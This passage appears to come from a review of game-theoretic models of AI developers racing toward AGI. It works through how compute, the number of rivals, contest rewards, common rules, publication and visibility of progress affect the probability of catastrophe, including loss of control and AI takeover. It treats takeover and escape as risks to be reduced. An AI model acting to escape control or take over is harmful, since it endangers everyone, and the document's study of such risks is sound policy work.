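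The last column of the table shows that ten times the compute lowers the risk from 23.9 to 21.4 percent with two firms, leaves it unchanged with three and raises it from 27.4 to 29.1 percent with six. A firm deciding whether to move some labour from safety to speed compares winning now with staying in the race. The value of staying depends on how the race is likely to end and how soon, and more compute for everyone brings the end closer. With two firms, the ending is good on average, so a firm loses less by not winning now and can put more into safety. With six firms, the ending is bad on average, so bringing it closer makes staying in the race worse, and each firm puts more of its compute into speed in the hope of winning first.

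The changes in the example are small for a tenfold increase in compute. They also rest on the assumption that safety depends on the share of compute given to safety research rather than the amount. If it depended on the amount, ten times the compute would allow much more safety research at any given share, and the risk could fall even when the race has a somewhat negative expected value.

The result matters for automated research labour because better agents act like extra resources. A developer whose agents double their output on the same chips has more research labour to divide, and so do its rivals if their agents improve too. In this model, the extra labour always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer depends on how many firms are racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also draw conclusions for mergers, limits on compute and public AI projects.

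### When a close rival does not reduce safety

So far, labour that goes to speed has always come at the expense of safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the strength of this trade-off vary. Each player buys compute at a price and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is

*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^*β*,

where *X*ₚ is the compute spent on performance, and safety is

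*s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^*α* · *p*^(−*θ*),

where *X*ₛ is the compute spent on safety. Here *s* is neither a share nor a probability, but the odds that a player does not cause a disaster. Odds of 9 mean a 90 percent chance of no disaster. *A* and *B* are constants for how productive the player is, and *α* and *β* say how steeply safety and performance rise with compute. A player's chance of winning is its performance divided by everyone's total, which corresponds to *k* = *β* in the formula above. In their worked cases *β* is 0.5, so this is a mild contest.

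The important parameter is *θ*, because the elasticity of safety with respect to performance is −*θ*. If safety spending stays the same, a 1 percent rise in performance changes the odds of safety by about −*θ* percent. Suppose a close rival makes a developer raise performance by 10 percent when its odds of safety are 9. If *θ* is 2, the odds fall to 7.4 and the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 90 to 88 percent. If *θ* is 0, safety does not change. If *θ* is −1, better performance makes the system safer, and the odds rise to 9.9.

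Jensen and colleagues conclude that when *θ* is low, developers maintain high levels of safety even if their capabilities are similar, but when *θ* is high, bringing developers closer together gives them a reason to cut corners. They give no cutoff for this conclusion, which they reach while explaining which developer a government should subsidise. The paper's exact thresholds apply to other results, such as the finding that more expensive compute makes two identical players safer only if *θ* is above *α*/*β*. Because they could not solve the model by hand, they used a program to find the equilibria and accepted each claim if it held at all the parameter values they tried, so the claims are well tested but not proved.

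It is unclear whether *θ* is low for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues point out that buyers of self-driving cars want performance and safety together, and cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved in similar ways as language models grew. But both cases concern harms that customers or testers can see. Gan assumes a high *θ* for loss of control, the danger that matters most in crunch time, reasoning that stronger models are more prone to unintended goals and harder to control. A developer's *θ* could therefore be low for offensive answers but high for loss of control.

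Even when *θ* is 0, safety holds steady as performance rises only if the developer can add performance without taking compute from safety. The players in this model can, because they buy as much compute as they want at the going price, but a developer with a fixed research budget cannot. If a developer that gives 25 percent of its budget to safety moves one percentage point of the budget to speed, its safety compute falls by 4 percent and its performance compute rises by 1.3 percent. If *α* and *β* are equal, the system stays as safe as before only if a 1 percent gain in performance brings a 3 percent gain in safety, which means a *θ* of −3. For a developer that starts at 9 percent, *θ* would have to be about −10. It is hard to think of a kind of safety that improves that fast from performance gains alone.

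Real developers are somewhere between the two cases, since they can take compute from their customers. Suppose again that a developer uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety. When a rival gets close, it moves 20 points from customers to capability research. Safety still gets 5 percent of all compute, but its share of research compute falls from 9 to 7 percent. If *θ* is 0, the developer's models are as safe as before, but its customers get slower or scarcer service. If *θ* is 1 or 2, the same safety effort now has to cover a more capable and more dangerous system.

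## Why each developer counts only part of the risk it adds

In Gan's model, developers speed up by taking compute from their customers, while safety's share of all compute stays at 5 percent. The model estimates how much faster competing developers go than they would under a single limit that binds them all, and which pressures cause the difference. Its probabilities describe a scenario and do not forecast real risk.

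### How research turns into hazard

Capability *F* runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. It grows each month at the rate

*φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*),

where *K* is installed compute, *x* is the fraction of it that goes to capability research, and *φ*(*F*) is how productive research is with a model of capability *F*. Compute doubles every six months, and *φ* rises tenfold over the takeoff period.

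Meanwhile safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which grows by 0.086 a month however fast capability advances. The hazard at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard) × *e*^(−*S*).

State hazard comes from running models at a given level of capability, so it builds up with every month spent at that level. Step hazard comes from training the next, stronger model, which may behave in ways nobody has seen, so this hazard builds up with every gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Gan assumes each accounts for half of the hazard at full speed. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by *e*^(−1.03), or 0.36.

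At full speed, developers put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months. The cumulative hazard is then 1.39, which means a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

A slower developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also spends more time there. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net fall in cumulative hazard if development takes one month longer. At full speed, the additional knowledge lowers the hazard by about 0.108 and the longer exposure raises it by about 0.026, so *V* is about 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. If all developers took one month longer, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. When developers are already slower, another month reduces the hazard by less because less hazard remains to remove. At a research share of 3.1 percent, *V* is 2.75 percent a month.

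This argument depends on safety knowledge accumulating over time. If it did not, a slower takeoff would only prolong exposure to the risk, and even developers acting together would have no reason to slow down.

### The hurdle for one more month

Gan's baseline has three developers, each with its own compute and models. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three businesses, and each developer accounts for a third of the total hazard. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3*B*. The prize is therefore half of the industry's value, a fraction Gan calls *π*.

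Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning the prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by *e*^*κ*, where *κ*, the contest sensitivity, is 0.075. A developer that arrives one year before both of its two rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together. Developers also discount the future at a rate *r* of 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year.

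Suppose all three developers are at full speed and one considers finishing a month later by cutting its research share from 50 to about 42 percent. It accounts for a third of the hazard, so the cumulative hazard that all three face would fall by a third of 8.25 percent, or 2.75 percent, and its expected payoff would rise by about as much. But it would lose 0.25 percent of its payoff because everything arrives a month later, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. The gain and the losses cancel out, so the developer has no reason to slow down, and full speed is a Nash equilibrium.

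The other two developers would each gain about 4 percent from the same delay, because the hazard would fall and their odds of winning the prize would rise. The developer deciding whether to slow down ignores these gains.

For *N* developers, the delay is worthwhile to the one making it if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

The left side is its part of the reduction in hazard. The right side is what it loses through discounting and worse odds of winning. Multiplying by *N* gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

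*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Under a common rule, all developers slow down together. Nobody's odds of winning change, and the decision counts the whole reduction in hazard, so a delay only has to satisfy *V* ≥ *r*. With three developers, the hurdle is 8.25 percent a month when they race, which Gan rounds to 8.3, and 0.25 percent under the common rule. Racing developers therefore reject a month of delay that lowers the hazard by between 0.25 and 8.25 percent, even though it would benefit them jointly.

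Discounting adds 0.25 points to the racing hurdle. The hazard externality, the added risk that falls on the other developers, adds (*N* − 1)*r*, or 0.50 points. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5 points.

This split makes the contest look more dominant than it is, for two reasons. First, a developer that slows down for a month loses only 2.5 percent of its payoff through the contest. That becomes 7.5 points in the hurdle because the developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so the externality accounts for two thirds of the contest's part. Second, Gan fitted *κ* to a research share of 50 percent that he had assumed, so its value is not a measurement. The calculation still shows that discounting and the externality alone, at 0.75 percent together, cannot explain such a fast race in a takeoff this dangerous.

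### Racing, a common rule and the cases between

Gan also removes each pressure separately. To remove the contest, he awards the prize to a random developer regardless of speed. To remove the externality, he has each developer count all the hazard that its own research adds. The table gives the results for three developers. The 37 months in the second row follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

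| | Hurdle, percent a month | Capability research, share of all compute | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, no externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality, no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, so by the end of the 69 months, a research share of 0.06 percent is more than one and a half times all the compute a developer had at the start. It is doubtful that anyone would keep buying chips at that rate for almost six years while using nearly all of them to serve customers.

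The common rule also raises safety's share of research compute, from 9 percent in the race to about 99 percent, without moving any compute into safety. Safety research gets 5 percent of all compute in every row of the table.

The 69 months depend on the low discount rate of 3 percent a year. At 9 percent, the common rule's hurdle would be 0.75 percent, and the developers would jointly choose the third row, with 55 months and a risk of 12 percent. A deadline changes the result much more. If the common rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent. This case may be more realistic for a rule that binds only US companies, because China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted development, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from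 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Even with the deadline, the common rule lowers the risk by 28 percentage points. If one developer slowed to the common share on its own, the risk would fall by only about a quarter as much.

### Why the order of removal matters

The risk is 75 percent under racing and 6 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that gap depends on whether it is removed before or after the externality. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers the risk from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that lowers it to 6 percent, which closes 39 percent of the gap. The average of the contest's two shares is about 65 percent.

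The order in which the two pressures are removed matters because they multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every benefit of speed were three times as large, including the better odds of winning the prize. The externality multiplies the common rule's hurdle of 0.25 percent by 3 and the contest multiplies it by 11, which gives 8.25 percent. If either pressure is removed, the other supports a research share of only 0.33 or 3.1 percent, depending on which remains. So whichever pressure is removed first appears to have caused most of the risk.

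For policy, the 91 percent figure is relevant if a government could remove the reward for speed and do nothing else, and the 39 percent figure is relevant if developers already had to take into account all the risk they add. Neither is the contest's true share of the risk, because most of the risk in Gan's race exists only when developers are rewarded for speed and also ignore part of the risk they add.

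### A less dangerous takeoff

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. He takes this figure from the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022), which gave it as the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe comes first. Gan considers it a cautious lower case because the forecast does not assume that developers race at full speed.

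Because there is less hazard to remove, the value of a month at full speed falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent. The common rule now lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, a gap of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of this gap if done first and 20 percent if done second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality now accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

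This reversal occurs because Gan again sets *κ* so that racing developers choose a research share of 50 percent. When the takeoff is less dangerous, developers have less reason to slow down, so a much weaker contest is enough to keep them at that share. Gan's equations imply that a one-year head start then multiplies a developer's odds by about 1.1, compared with 2.5 in the baseline. The contest now multiplies the hurdle by 2.3, and the externality still multiplies it by 3.

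The two calibrations therefore differ in how much a year's lead improves a company's chance of dominating the market, which researchers could in principle study. If the danger is 25 percent and a lead is still worth as much as in the baseline, the equations imply that developers would put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, the most that the fixed safety share allows.

Greater danger therefore slows the race in Gan's model, all else equal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion because the loss from a catastrophe cancels out in its model. The loss does not cancel out in Gan's model, where a developer that slows down lowers the total risk and counts a third of the reduction.

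Gan's calibration fails if the danger is below about 11.8 percent. At 10 percent, the value of a month at full speed is 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent hurdle from discounting and the externality, so developers would go faster than 50 percent even if speed did not improve their chance of winning the prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although those surveys do not assume a race at full speed. Someone who believes the risk is that low can still conclude that developers go too fast, but not that the contest drives them to do so.

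### More developers

A single developer in this model would choose the same speed as under the common rule, because it has no rivals and bears the whole hazard itself. Each extra developer raises the hurdle, since every developer counts a smaller fraction of the hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from. In the first four columns of the table, Gan holds the industry's total hazard at a given research share constant as the number of developers changes. The last column follows from his formula for the case where each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard.

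| Developers | Hurdle, percent a month | Capability research, share of all compute | Probability of catastrophe | Hurdle if each brings its own hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% | 8.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 81% | 7.5 |

The first rival again adds the most risk, raising it from 6 to 53 percent. The second adds another 22 percentage points, the third adds 6, and the fourth adds none because developers have already reached the 95 percent limit.

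In the last column, the hurdle hardly changes, and it falls slightly after three developers. As the industry grows, the prize becomes a smaller part of each developer's prospects, while a developer's own research stays just as dangerous to it, so developers might slow down a little. Gan finds that the total risk still rises in all the cases he calculated, from one to five developers, because more of them are doing dangerous research.

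Whether a fourth developer makes the others race faster thus depends on whether its research adds new danger or replaces danger that would have existed anyway. In Gan's model, developers also keep all their compute when another joins. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, developers share a fixed pool of compute, so a newcomer leaves less for everyone else. The two results therefore concern different questions about market structure.

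### Full publication

Gan finds that developers move at the common rule's speed, without limits on their research, if they all publish every capability finding at once. They then advance along one shared frontier, which removes the contest.

The hazard externality would disappear as well. With three developers, one that raises its research share by 3 points raises the shared average by 1 point. This brings its own arrival forward and raises the shared hazard, but both effects are a third as large as they would be if it were working alone. These reductions cancel out, so the developer weighs the whole value of a month only against discounting. Its hurdle is *r*, and the average research share falls to 0.06 percent. If only the contest disappeared and developers kept separate frontiers, the share would be 0.33 percent.

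If developers published late or incompletely, part of the contest would return, and a secret finding would be worth more the better everyone else complied. Limiting publication to domestic companies would require controls on foreign access. Without those controls, publication would help foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. The model also omits the harm that people might do with published methods, since the only danger it includes is losing control of AI. Gan's result is a good explanation of why secrecy makes racing worse, but a weak argument for publishing everything.

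### What the model assumes

The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, which offers it "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe. In its example, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if three companies go through the takeoff period at full speed in 18 months. If the government limited the risk each company may run, the chance would fall to around 40 percent.

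Gan uses the 40 percent reduction to work out how quickly safety knowledge accumulates, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would achieve the same reduction. But the AI Futures Project expects its regime both to slow companies down and to give them a reason to withdraw models that misbehave, choose safer designs and spend more on monitoring. If part of the reduction comes from those measures, a month of delay achieves less than Gan's calibration implies.

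If safety knowledge accumulated a quarter more slowly, racing would be more dangerous, but a common rule would still help. A 12-month pause would leave a risk of 60 percent instead of 40 percent. Racing developers would put 95 percent of their compute into capability research and run a risk of 89 percent, while the common rule would reduce the risk to about 7 percent.

Another weakness is that the 50 percent equilibrium depends on the length of the takeoff period. Gan reports median forecasts by the AI Futures Project of between 9 and 18 months, but when the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes 50 percent an equilibrium. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so going faster reduces exposure more. With a 9-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals choose 50 percent would do better either to slow down almost completely or to go as fast as possible.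 If *κ* stays at 0.075, all developers race at 95 percent. With takeoffs of 9 and 12 months, the risk is still above 75 percent in the race and below 10 percent under the common rule.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) also assumed that racing developers put 50 percent of their compute into capability research. Gan cites one frontier developer's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than paying customers, including safety research and internal use. The exact share does not matter much. When Gan fits the model to a racing share of 25 percent, the race has a risk of 66 percent, compared with 79 percent at a share of 75 percent.

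The contest sensitivity, *κ*, matters much more for the model's prediction of how fast developers will go. With half the baseline *κ*, they put 8 percent of their compute into capability research and the risk falls to 49 percent. With twice the baseline, the share rises to the 95 percent limit. No one has measured how sensitive the real contest is, so the model supports any particular speed less well than it supports the claim that developers race faster than they would jointly choose.

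The 5 percent safety share is also an assumption. Developers in the racing model gain nothing from serving customers, so a developer free to choose would move customer compute into safety research without lowering its own payoff. Gan avoids this by fixing the share. His model therefore explains why developers do too much capability research, but not why they would choose a safety share of 5 percent rather than 10 or 2. He also tests rules that impose a higher share on every developer, and finds that racing developers respond by speeding up.

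In the second paper, Gan assigns a value to customer services and lets the safety share change. Moving compute from customers to safety research, with more of it early in the takeoff period, cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent and reduces the services customers receive during that period by 11.5 percent. But in that model a regulator sets the shares of a single developer and a deadline represents its rivals, so no competitor responds when the developer puts more into safety.

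## When mutual restraint can be an equilibrium

In Gan's model, racing developers choose their speed once, so a developer that slows down cannot lead its rivals to do the same. Real developers can watch each other and adjust their speed, so each might slow down because the others do, even without a regulator to enforce it. Whether such restraint can last depends on how dangerous developers believe racing is and how quickly each would notice another speeding up.

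### Two developers, two choices

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the problem to a game with two players and two choices. The players are countries, such as the United States and China, but the game fits two companies equally well. Each player either restrains itself or races. Racing is faster but gives less priority to reducing risk. One player is certain to build AGI first and gets *A*, while the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained player is first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either player races, both bear a cost *c*, the expected harm from a catastrophe.

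As an illustration (the numbers are not RAND's), let *A* be 100, *B* 20 and *x* 0.2, and suppose a catastrophe would cost each developer 200. If racing adds 5 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, *c* is 10. One developer's payoffs are then:

| Its own choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 60 | 26 |
| Race | 74 | 50 |

A developer gets 14 more by racing than by showing restraint if its rival is restrained, and 24 more if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the three-developer example at the start.

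If racing adds 20 percentage points instead, *c* is 40:

| Its own choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 60 | −4 |
| Race | 44 | 20 |

Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, but restraint is now the better reply to a rival that restrains itself, so mutual racing and mutual restraint are both Nash equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a parable in which hunters must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Abraham and colleagues use the more general term "coordination game".

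The believed probability of catastrophe turns one game into the other. A developer that races against a restrained rival raises its chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent. Since first place is worth 80 more than second, this gains it 24. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain exceeds the cost,

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a stag hunt if the cost is larger. In the example the two are equal at a probability of 12 percent. A more valuable second place lowers that threshold. If *B* were 70, the gain from racing alone would be only 9, and a believed probability of 4.5 percent would be enough for a stag hunt.

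Even in a stag hunt, a developer needs to trust its rival. When *c* is 40, a developer that restrains itself gains 16 if its rival does the same and loses 24 if it doesn't, so restraint is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 60 percent likely to restrain itself. This threshold rises to 80 percent if racing adds 15 points to the risk, and falls to 24 percent if it adds 50.

Mutual restraint also requires developers to have similar views of the danger, as Abraham and colleagues assume they do, because one optimistic developer can lead both to race. Suppose one believes that racing adds 5 points to the risk and the other believes it adds 20. The first will race whatever the other does. If the second knows this, it does better to race too, because it expects a payoff of 20 from racing and −4 from restraint.

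It is hard to tell from public statements which game developers think they are playing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". A preference for a joint pause over a joint race fits both tables. The tables differ in whether a developer would still race if it were sure that its rivals had stopped. Hassabis's answer suggests a stag hunt, but it is weak evidence because it didn't commit him to anything.

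In RAND's model, racing together remains an equilibrium however large *c* is, because the model assumes that the second developer to race adds no danger, which the authors list among their simplifications. If the second racer instead adds half as much danger as the first, a developer facing a racing rival prefers to race only while *c* is below 48, which corresponds to a probability of 24 percent. Mutual racing is then the only equilibrium below 12 percent, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria between 12 and 24 percent, and mutual restraint is the only equilibrium above 24 percent.

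### Holding back for fear of the response

Restraint is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly. In RAND's second model, the players choose whether to race or restrain themselves in every round until AGI arrives, which is equally likely in each round. They can use a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both restrain themselves until one races, and then both race in every later round.

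Suppose the payoffs are those in the first table, AGI arrives with a probability of 10 percent per round, and, for now, earnings before AGI don't count. A developer that keeps restraining itself expects 60. If it starts racing, it gets 74 if AGI arrives in that round, before its rival can react, and otherwise expects 50. Racing is therefore worth 52.4 on average, so the developer holds back. If the arrival probability is 50 percent, racing is worth 62 and the developer races. The threat of retaliation deters racing as long as the probability is below about 42 percent.

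A round is in effect the time a rival needs to notice and respond. RAND's model keeps the probability that AGI arrives within that time constant, but during a takeoff it would rise. Restraint that had held for years could break down once each developer starts to think that AGI may arrive before anyone can react to a breach. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, restraint fails from the beginning. Nobody holds back in the last round, so nobody has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

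Earnings before AGI can also make the threat too weak to prevent racing. Suppose developers that race earn 1 more in each round than restrained ones, which is a hundredth of the first prize. At an arrival probability of 10 percent, a developer then expects 61.4 from breaking the agreement and 60 from keeping it. Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is far away, the grim trigger can sustain restraint if joint restraint pays better in the meantime than joint racing. This might be so if racing mainly means overspending on compute, but not if it brings better products to market sooner.

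### Choosing speed at every moment

In practice a developer can also slow down a little, or pause until a rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model of two firms and a steadily rising safety threshold. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speed. The threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or of society's preparedness, rises at a speed *g* between 0 and 1. The hazard above it may grow with the distance, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit is proportional to

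*e*^(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂),

where *A*₁ is its own capability and *A*₂ its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate *β*.

Suppose, again for illustration, that *α* is 0.4, *β* is 0.3, *g* is 0.5 and the discount rate is 20 percent a year, with a constant hazard above the threshold. A year of racing raises a firm's profits by about 11 percent if its rival also races and by 49 percent if its rival stands still.

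Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, which here means advancing only as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at 5 percent a year with no danger. Each unit of current profit is then worth 1/(0.20 − 0.05), or 6.7. If both race, profits grow at 10 percent a year but the hazard *λ* works like extra discounting, so the value is 1/(0.20 + *λ* − 0.10). The two values are equal when

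*λ* = (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),

which is 5 percent a year. Below this hazard, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, whatever the firms threaten. A firm that races from a level start is never behind, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much, whatever its rival does. It can therefore guarantee itself the value of racing, which at a low hazard is more than pacing gives.

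The cutoff is higher for a firm that expects its rival to race regardless. When both firms give up a unit of capability, each loses *α* but regains *β* from the other's slower progress, whereas a firm that slows down alone loses the full *α*. If that firm is ahead, slowing to the threshold's speed is worthwhile only when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, or 20 percent a year in the example. Above that level, racing at all times is not a credible plan, because a firm that found itself ahead would slow down even if its rival never did.

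Between 5 and 20 percent, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both equilibria. At 10 percent, each firm gets 6.7 if both pace and 5.0 if both race, but neither can reach the better outcome by itself. This is again a stag hunt, with the same three regions as when the second racer adds half as much danger as the first.

The speed of safety progress moves both cutoffs:

| Safety speed *g* | Only racing below | Only pacing above |
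|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% a year | 32% a year |
| 0.5 | 5% a year | 20% a year |
| 0.8 | 2% a year | 8% a year |

When safety advances quickly, keeping to the threshold slows growth only a little, so a lower hazard is enough for firms to choose restraint. At a hazard of 10 percent, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 removes the racing equilibrium. If the firms' own safety research could raise *g*, which the model rules out, a larger safety share would make mutual restraint easier to sustain, a benefit missing from the earlier race models. But each firm would still be using its own resources on research that also helps its rival.

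Fast safety progress does not always remove the racing equilibrium. If the hazard is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance from it, firms that race while safety rises quickly move into danger only slowly. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing then remains an equilibrium at low enough hazards, even as *g* approaches 1.

Patience supports restraint only when the hazard rises with distance, because the worst danger then comes late in the race and an impatient firm gives it little weight. When the hazard is constant, the cutoffs don't depend on the discount rate.

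### Why the follower races and the leader may pause

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. Its progress adds no danger while the other firm is ahead, because the hazard depends only on the leader's capability. Catching up also lets the two firms start pacing together sooner. If the follower slowed down too, the leader would have to wait longer and might prefer not to.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case, with other parameter values, in which a leader is on the threshold with a small lead and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs. Racing at once is worth 0.345 per unit of the leader's current profit. Slowing down until the follower is level is worth 0.340 if the follower then keeps racing and, by their equations, 0.370 if it paces. The leader's better choice therefore depends on what the follower will do after catching up. The follower's sprint reveals little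 about that, because it would sprint whether it planned to race or pace afterward.

A longer lead makes the leader less willing to slow down, since it must give up more before the benefit arrives. In the illustrative example, the equations imply that a leader on the threshold slows down at a hazard of 10 percent only if its lead is worth less than about 14 months of full-speed development. At 6 percent, the limit is under 3 months. In the 2013 model, a long lead makes the leader more willing to slow down, because it can use the lead for safety work and still win the whole prize. Here, the lead itself earns money, and slowing down uses it up. Above the upper cutoff, the leader slows down however long its lead is.

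Starting late can also rule out restraint. If two equally advanced firms are already above the threshold, restraint requires them to pause until safety catches up, and the hazard remains while they wait. At a hazard of 10 percent, the example's firms do this only if they are less than about 14 months of development past the threshold, which means a pause of at most 28 months. Beyond that point both prefer to keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, a leader slightly above it may race a little further before pausing, because the first steps add little danger.

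Restraint that benefits both firms can still be risky. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can condition their behaviour on the whole history of play, and care enough about growth, some equilibria give both firms higher payoffs than pacing does. In these equilibria the firms take turns developing past the threshold, which might be worse for everyone else.

### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

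The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. But companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm can then race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds.

Pacing is possible at every lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff and at no lag if it is below the lower one. Between the cutoffs, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough. With the illustrative values, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 5 months at a hazard of 6 percent a year and 28 months at 10 percent. Joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so prompt disclosure can make restraint possible but does not ensure it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing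 to reveal internal progress, for instance to an evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

Secrecy may do more harm than this version suggests, because it assumes that a model creates no danger until the firm deploys it. A loss of control could begin with a model that only the company's own researchers use. Automated research labour may also lengthen the lag. If a company reassigned thousands of agents from safety to capability research, outsiders would have little to notice until the resulting model appeared.

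*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two papers, assumes instead that stopping is final and that the danger comes only from developing more capable technology, so a firm that has stopped can go on earning from what it has built. Full visibility then guarantees restraint rather than only making it possible. In every equilibrium, firms stop development by the point where the hazard outweighs the gain from pulling further ahead of an equally advanced rival, though no earlier than a monopolist would.

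In the stag hunt table, if one developer can stop permanently and visibly before the other decides, the other gets 60 by stopping and 44 by racing. It therefore stops too, which gives the first developer good reason to stop. The same move fails in the prisoner's dilemma, because the other developer gets 74 by racing and 60 by stopping. The stag hunt result extends to more than two firms, since each firm that stops knows the remaining ones will see it.

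If firms take a long time to detect that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When detection is faster, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Development therefore overshoots, and the upper limit on the overshoot shrinks in proportion to the average delay.

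Faster detection can still make things worse when trust is limited. In another version of the model, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. At low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. At high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection reduces the downside of waiting to see whether the rival stops, so at intermediate trust it can lead firms to wait instead of stopping immediately. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

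### When knowing more raises the risk

Models of a single race to a prize give less favourable results for openness. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases in the 2013 model. In one, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own. In the last, all teams know all capabilities. For two teams, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster, where *µ* is again the maximum capability:

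| Enmity | *µ* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Each then has an even chance of winning, so it has much to lose by cutting corners and making its own victory more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, and when all capabilities are public, the closely matched ones do.

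The report's abstract says that danger increases the more teams know, but its formulas support this only in part. At an enmity of 0.5, publishing every team's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own when *µ* is 1, but more dangerous when *µ* is 5. This is because, when *µ* is large, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation at an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are safer than private ones when the race's decisiveness *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. As *m* falls, luck plays a larger part, and two closely matched teams that know each other's capabilities soon stop cutting corners. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability responds less to the change, so the risk falls more slowly when capabilities are private. Teams that know neither capability are still at least as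 safe as teams that know only their own.

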